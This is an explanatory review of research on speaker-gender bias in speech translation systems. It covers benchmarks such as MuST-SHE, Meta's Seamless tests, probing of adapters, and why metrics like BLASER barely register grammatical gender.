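These findings come from two older architectures and only a few hundred words per language. The finding about the role of "I" applies mostly to the Transformer, where words referring to the speaker ranked first in 43% to 54% of reversed cases, compared with 15% to 20% for the Conformers. Conti and colleagues did not test speech language models, which may work differently.

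### Why better translators can be worse for women

Newer end-to-end systems often draw on text translation, and this can make them lose the gender cue in the speaker's voice. Gaido and colleagues trained a speech model partly to imitate a text translation model, which used the correct gender for only 16% of the covered feminine words in Italian Category 1. The final speech model translated much better overall than the older S-Transformer, but it reached only 34% on these words, compared with 50% for S-Transformer.

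Later systems connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, which compresses the encoder's output and converts it into a form the text model can use. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* measures how much information about the speaker's gender remains after this step. It uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts gender from a model's internal representation. The probe's average F1 score was 95 for the Transformer that Conti and colleagues studied. For ZeroSwot, which Costa-jussà and Gállego helped to develop, it was 90 before the adapter and 61 after it.

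ZeroSwot translated better than the Transformer, but its average gender accuracy for women was 51%, compared with the Transformer's 79%. Meta's SeamlessM4T was even less accurate for women. Across three models and three languages, the probe's success almost perfectly predicted gender accuracy, though three models are too few to establish a general rule.

### When the topic suggests a different gender

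Audio language models may also process the speaker's voice but give more weight to a stereotype about the topic. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested this on five speech-to-speech models in English, Spanish and Mandarin. They wrote first-person passages about stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics, without any words that reveal the speaker's gender. A male and a female synthetic voice read each passage, which gave 180 recordings. They then asked each model to name the speaker's gender in one word.

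These are the percentages of wrong answers. In the last three columns, the stereotype contradicted the voice.

| Model | Topic matches voice, all languages | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio | 2 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

OpenAI's gpt-audio could recognise the voices, since it made almost no mistakes when the topic matched the voice, but it followed the topic when the two conflicted. Kimi-Audio followed the voice every time in English and Spanish, and Gemini and Step-Audio-2 followed it in more than half of the conflicting cases overall. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write in their abstract that every model decides from the content and not the voice. The data do show that, pooled over the three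 languages, a more feminine topic made every model more likely to answer "female".

The models' summaries had a similar bias, with the choice between "he" and "she" for the speaker generally shifting with the topic. But the only translation task was from first-person Spanish and Mandarin into English, where the models had no reason to mark gender and added no gendered pronouns. The study therefore can't show whether these models would write "diventata" or "diventato". It gives researchers a reason to test this, but MuST-SHE alone would not be enough because it doesn't vary topic and voice independently.

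### Should a system infer gender from a voice?

*Addressing Speaker Gender Bias in Large Scale Speech Translation Systems* (Bansal, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) makes the practical case for using the speaker's voice. The baseline model at Microsoft was trained on 75,000 hours of speech with machine-translated targets. In Italian Category 1, its gender accuracy was 97% for men and 9% for women. The researchers used GPT-4 to write masculine and feminine versions of the translations of 2 million utterances, then trained the model further on the versions that matched the speaker. Accuracy rose to 85% for women and was 96% for men. The objection that this method assigns speakers a gender also applies to the baseline, which nearly always assigned women the wrong one.

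Gaido and colleagues object that voice is a poor guide to gender for transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. MuST-SHE takes each speaker's gender from the pronouns in their TED profile, which avoids guessing, but the talks include almost no speakers whose voices don't match those pronouns, so the dataset can't be used to test this objection. We can therefore learn very little from an accuracy of 85% about the people most at risk from voice-based guesses. Liu and colleagues also decline to endorse gender recognition, and suggest that developers test models that can express uncertainty or refuse to answer.

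If speakers choose which gender forms to use, the system doesn't have to guess from their voices. Gaido and colleagues trained separate models for masculine and feminine forms, then requested the opposite of what the voice suggested. In Italian, the masculine model used the requested gender for 94% of covered words spoken by women, and the feminine model did so for 65% of those spoken by men. A single model with a gender tag reached only 38% and 46%, because the speaker's voice still affected its output.

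Bansal and colleagues got a single model to follow such requests much more reliably. It has masculine, feminine and automatic modes, which the user selects with a marker at the start of the output. Its training data included men's voices with feminine translations and women's voices with masculine ones, so that it would learn to ignore the voice when the user had chosen a gender. Across all speakers in Spanish and Italian, it used the chosen gender for 88% to 90% of covered words. Automatic mode still infers gender from the voice, and was right for about 81% of women's words and 91% of men's.

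User choice is the better option when people are translating their own speech, and automatic mode should not be the default there. User choice doesn't help someone who wants subtitles for a stranger's talk, but neutral wording could, and systems sometimes produce it by accident. For example, one woman in MuST-SHE says skiing "paralyzed me". The reference translation uses the feminine "paralizzata", but all three systems that Gaido and colleagues examined wrote "mi paralizzò", a verb form that doesn't mark gender.

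Conti and colleagues note that models rarely produce neutral alternatives on their own, and that no speech benchmark has annotations for them comparable to MuST-SHE's. Under MuST-SHE's scoring, a neutral translation such as "mi paralizzò" falls outside coverage, so a system that learned to avoid gendering speakers would get no credit and a lower coverage score.

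## Synthetic speech in many languages: the tests of Meta's Seamless models

MuST-SHE has full sections for only three target languages, Spanish, French and Italian, and people had to check its segments by hand. Meta's SeamlessM4T, released in August 2023, translates English speech into text in 95 languages. To test the model in as many of these languages as possible, Costa-jussà and her colleagues at Meta returned to scripted sentences and had a speech synthesiser read them.

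### Two tests from one set of sentences

The sentences come from *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023), a written test that puts 118 descriptions of people into three English patterns: "I'm a ... person", "I have friends who are ... people" and "What do you think about ... children?" Professional linguists translated the resulting 325 sentences into 50 languages. The descriptions cover 13 characteristics, such as religion, age and disability, but they aren't a typical sample, because the team chose 89 of them for having previously led to toxic output or unreliable translations.

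The English sentences don't specify gender. Where the other language marks it, the linguists wrote a masculine and a feminine version, so "I'm a homemaker" became "Soy amo de casa" and "Soy ama de casa" in Spanish. The researchers can use these sentences to test translation in both directions.

The overgeneralisation test uses translation from English into the gendered language. For example, the system translates "I'm a homemaker", and the researchers score the output against both a masculine and a feminine reference. Higher scores against the masculine references over many sentences mean that the system tends to use masculine forms.

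In the robustness test, the system translates both Spanish sentences into English, and both should come out as "I'm a homemaker". It doesn't have to choose a gender, so this test measures whether it translates sentences about women as accurately as sentences about men. Costa-jussà and colleagues give an example from NLLB, Meta's text translation model. It correctly translated "Tengo amigos huérfanos" as "I have friends who are orphans", but it turned the feminine "Tengo amigas huérfanas" into "I have friends who are widows".

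In text translation, NLLB scored about 8 points higher on spBLEU, a variant of BLEU, against masculine references than against feminine ones. In the robustness test, it scored almost 4 points higher on masculine sources. The researchers also scored the output against both references at once, which counts either gender as correct. This raised the score by only 0.7 points over the masculine references alone, so NLLB can't have produced many feminine forms. They think the few it did produce were mostly stereotypes. For example, NLLB translated "I'm a homemaker" as "Yo soy una ama de casa".

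### What SeamlessM4T scored

Barrault, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *SeamlessM4T*, a report with Costa-jussà as corresponding author, synthesised speech from the 325 sentences in 19 languages. For every language except English, they made two sets of recordings, one from the masculine text and one from the feminine. The sentences average six words, which is too short for BLEU to work well, so they used chrF, which compares sequences of characters. Because the synthesiser's output varies from run to run, they averaged each measurement over three runs.

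They express the difference between the masculine score (M) and the feminine score (F) as a share of the lower one:

Δ = (M − F) / min(M, F)

SeamlessM4T-Large scored 49.9 against masculine references and 45.0 against feminine ones, so its overgeneralisation gap is 4.9 / 45.0, or 10.9%. In the robustness test it scored 54.3 from masculine sources and 52.4 from feminine ones, a gap of 3.6%. The reported figure is 3.7%, presumably calculated from unrounded scores.

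The same team tested version 2 of the model at the end of 2023, in a second report by Barrault, Chung and colleagues (2023), *Seamless*. These are the results of both versions for speech-to-text translation, with a baseline for each test:

| Test | System | chrF, feminine | chrF, masculine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation (from English) | SeamlessM4T-Large | 45.0 | 49.9 | 10.9% |
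| | SeamlessM4T v2 | 45.2 | 50.2 | 11.1% |
| | Whisper + NLLB cascade | 47.4 | 52.7 | 11.2% |
| Robustness (into English) | SeamlessM4T-Large | 52.4 | 54.3 | 3.7% |
| | SeamlessM4T v2 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 3.3% |
| | Whisper | 50.4 | 52.1 | 3.4% |

SeamlessM4T-Large and the cascade have almost the same overgeneralisation gap. The gap also varies across languages in a similar way for both systems, with Catalan and Spanish near the top at 10 to 11 chrF points. This is likely because SeamlessM4T's text decoder started out as NLLB's, so both systems generate text with much the same model.

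Barrault and colleagues concluded that version 2 improved robustness but did not consistently reduce overgeneralisation to masculine forms. They wrote that better translation can help with robustness, while overgeneralisation seems to need its own techniques. The speech-to-text figures only weakly support the improvement, because the robustness gap shrank from 1.9 chrF points to 1.8 while the overgeneralisation gap grew from 4.9 to 5.0. The result for spoken output is clearer, because the overgeneralisation gap on chrF widened by 2.2 percentage points.

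An example from the second report also shows that the robustness test has little to do with choosing a gender. Version 2 translated the masculine form of a Spanish sentence about Zoroastrian friends as "I have friends who are Austrian people". In its translation of the feminine form, the friends were Romanian.

### Why a 10% gap is not 10% more masculine forms

In their summary, Barrault and colleagues describe the overgeneralisation gap as an average preference of about 10% for the masculine form. The gap is a difference between two chrF scores, and the masculine and feminine references often differ by only a few characters, so a 10% gap can reflect more than a slight excess of masculine translations over feminine ones.

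A system that outputs "Soy amo de casa." scores 100 against the masculine reference. It still scores about 63 against the feminine reference, "Soy ama de casa.", because the two sentences share most of their short character sequences. Getting the gender wrong therefore lowers the score by about 37 points in this sentence, and would lower it by less in a longer one.

Suppose that every sentence is like this one and that the system makes no other mistakes. It would have a gap of 10% if it used the masculine in 60% of the sentences and the feminine in 40%. If instead the masculine and feminine references were identical in three quarters of the sentences, the gap would also be about 10% if the system used the masculine in all the rest.

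Some references in this test are identical. When a language had no separate masculine or feminine translation of a sentence, Costa-jussà and colleagues used a neutral or generic one so that each set had 325 sentences. The Seamless evaluations probably used the same method, so a gap of 10.9% could reflect anything from a moderate preference to a near-total masculine default.

Other features of the sentences distort the gap in different directions. "Friends" can mean a mixed group, for which Spanish and French traditionally use the masculine plural, so some masculine translations are reasonable. In Thai, women generally use a first-person pronoun that men can also use, and Thai was the only language in which SeamlessM4T-Large did not score lower against the feminine references.

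In *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024), Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, including Costa-jussà, identified another flaw in the old test. "I am a wealthy person" becomes "Soy una persona rica" in Spanish whoever is speaking, because "persona" is a feminine noun. The test would count this correct translation as overgeneralisation to the feminine, which could hide part of a system's preference for the masculine.

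Their new dataset has about 6 million sentences in eight languages. Linguists translated the patterns, nouns and descriptions separately, with all the forms each one needs, and a program combined them into sentences. For the gender tests, the team kept only English sentences with both a masculine and a feminine translation. This left 12,628 sentences, all about "veterans" or "kids".

NLLB scored 12.24 chrF points higher against the masculine references in the new set, and 3.88 points higher on masculine sources. The first gap is more than twice SeamlessM4T's average of 4.9 points, but the comparison is rough because the new set covers only a few gendered languages, including Spanish, where SeamlessM4T already had a gap of 10 points. The new set also keeps plurals, so the problem of mixed groups remains. Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2025) still ran their gender tests on text in the final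 version of the paper, published at a workshop in August 2025.

### The voice in the recordings

In the Seamless evaluations, the masculine and feminine recordings differ in their words. The speaker's voice is not a test condition, although synthetic speech would have made it easy to play each sentence in both a male and a female voice.

This leaves some doubt about the overgeneralisation test. If the voice that reads "I'm a homemaker" sounds like a man's, an end-to-end system might produce "amo" because of the voice rather than a masculine default. The cascade's nearly identical gap suggests that the voice made little difference, since its translation step receives only text, but a test with several voices would be needed to confirm this.

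In a separate part of their report, Barrault and colleagues grouped recordings of the same sentence by different people and measured how much the chrF scores varied within each group. SeamlessM4T's scores varied less than Whisper's. But these translations were into English, so the comparison could not test whether the model would use "ama" for a woman speaking and "amo" for a man.

### An outside test with real speakers

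Researchers outside Meta ran the missing test in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, which uses the first-person segments of MuST-SHE to compare SeamlessM4T with ZeroSwot and the older Transformer that Conti and colleagues also studied.

The table gives averages over Spanish, French and Italian, with gender accuracy as a share of covered words. COMET is a learned measure of general translation quality, and the last two columns are the F1 scores of the probe for the speaker's gender.

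| Model | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | COMET | Probe, before adapter | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 14.3% | 90.3% | 80.4 | 68 | 54 |
| ZeroSwot | 50.7% | 74.9% | 83.9 | 90 | 61 |
| Older Transformer | 78.5% | 92.3% | 74.8 | no adapter | 95 |

SeamlessM4T translated better overall than the older model, but it gave most of the women's scored words the wrong gender. It used feminine forms for 14% of women's words and 10% of men's, a difference of less than 5 points. The plain cascade that Bentivogli and colleagues tested in 2020 had a difference of 8 points without access to the voice. Although SeamlessM4T receives the audio, it chose genders on these sentences much as a system without the audio would.

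Although the paper cites the report on the first SeamlessM4T, its appendix lists the checkpoint as "seamless-m4t-v2-large", so these results are for version 2, which has the smaller robustness gap. In Meta's own test, version 2 had an overgeneralisation gap of 11.1%. On MuST-SHE, which has about as many feminine words as masculine ones, it used the masculine for nearly nine in ten scored words. The two tests use different sentences, but the MuST-SHE figure gives a much better idea of what a woman using the model would experience.

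The researchers conclude that adapters tend to erase information about the speaker's gender. After SeamlessM4T's adapter, the probe did only slightly better than guessing. But this explanation fits ZeroSwot better than SeamlessM4T. Before the adapter, the probe reached only 68 on SeamlessM4T, compared with 95 on the older model, which means much of the information was already missing or hard to find. The researchers suggest that this may be because Meta trained SeamlessM4T on speech and text together, whereas ZeroSwot's developers trained only the speech side. If so, replacing the adapter would not be enough to restore the information.

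The line relating the probe's scores to gender accuracy has an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but it appears to be based on only nine points. The three points for each model lie close together, so the researchers in effect fitted the line to three models, which also differ in size, training data and design.

A model also doesn't always use the information it has. In each language, the older model gave 33 to 38 masculine translations for women whom the probe had correctly identified, and only two to four feminine ones for men. One woman describes herself as "a researcher, a professor and a new parent". The Italian translation used the feminine "ricercatrice" for "researcher" but the masculine "professore" for "professor". A stereotype about the job seems to have overridden the information in her voice.

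### A metric that barely registers gender

The choice of metric can also hide a bias. Barrault and colleagues scored SeamlessM4T's spoken translations with two metrics. ASR-chrF transcribes the translated speech and calculates chrF on the transcript. BLASER 2.0, which Costa-jussà co-developed, predicts translation quality from embeddings that represent the meaning of the source and the translation. The version in the Seamless evaluation also used a reference translation.

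When SeamlessM4T translated from English, the overgeneralisation gap was 10.6% measured by ASR-chrF and 0.6% measured by BLASER. The average difference in BLASER scores was 0.02, but it looks larger in the printed scores, 3.6 and 3.7, because they are rounded.

The speech recogniser in ASR-chrF can't be the main reason that the gap is larger on this metric than on BLASER, though Barrault and colleagues suggest it may add some bias. The chrF gap was just as large, at 10.9%, when SeamlessM4T produced text, which didn't need transcribing. The same contrast appears in text translation. In their 2024 shared task, Costa-jussà and colleagues tested the larger of two NLLB models, and its average scores give a gap of 9.6% on chrF but only 0.9% on BLASER.

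More likely, BLASER hardly reacts to grammatical gender. In the robustness test, where a change of gender can turn "orphans" into "widows", its gap was 2.9%, close to the 3.5% on ASR-chrF. BLASER seems to detect these errors because they change the sentence's meaning, whereas "amo" and "ama" mean almost the same thing.

In May 2026, Züfle, Liu and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity directly in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*. They used BLASER 2.0 to score pairs of translations of recordings from MuST-SHE. The two translations in each pair differed in gender, and only one was correct. BLASER 2.0 gave the correct translation a higher score in 52.0% of the pairs in Spanish, 51.6% in French and 51.7% in Italian, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

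BLASER's scores do depend on the recordings. When Züfle and colleagues replaced them with unrelated ones in another test, its agreement with human judgements fell from 24.4 to 9.0, on a scale where 100 is perfect. BLASER evidently uses what people say but not the sound of their voices.

SONAR, the encoder that produces BLASER's embeddings, may be the cause. Züfle and colleagues trained their own metric on top of SONAR, and a probe could recover little or nothing about the speaker's gender from it. They suspect that SONAR's training removes differences between voices because it brings sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever their language. They connect this with the earlier finding about adapters, which also fit speech to a representation designed for text. A metric built this way may miss the speaker's gender, as the models it evaluates do.

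The evidence for a link to the 0.6% gap is only suggestive. Züfle and colleagues used a version of BLASER that works without a reference and relies on the recording for the speaker's gender, while the version in the Seamless evaluation could compare the output with a reference in which the gender was visible. An experiment on text makes the link more plausible, though. Costa-jussà and colleagues used LASER, another encoder that represents meaning, to measure how similar masculine and feminine translations were to the English original. The masculine versions were significantly closer in 18 languages, but the average difference was never more than 0.04.

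BLASER's weakness matters most when the metric determines a ranking, as it did in the 2024 shared task. The task ranked systems by a "Gender Equity Score", which multiplies the average BLASER score by 20 and divides it by one plus the chrF gap, with chrF on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger NLLB model scored 80.7 and the smaller one 80.1. Costa-jussà and colleagues took this as a sign that better translation makes a model more robust to gender. But the larger model had the wider chrF gap in 17 of the 23 languages, and its average score was higher mainly because its translations were better.
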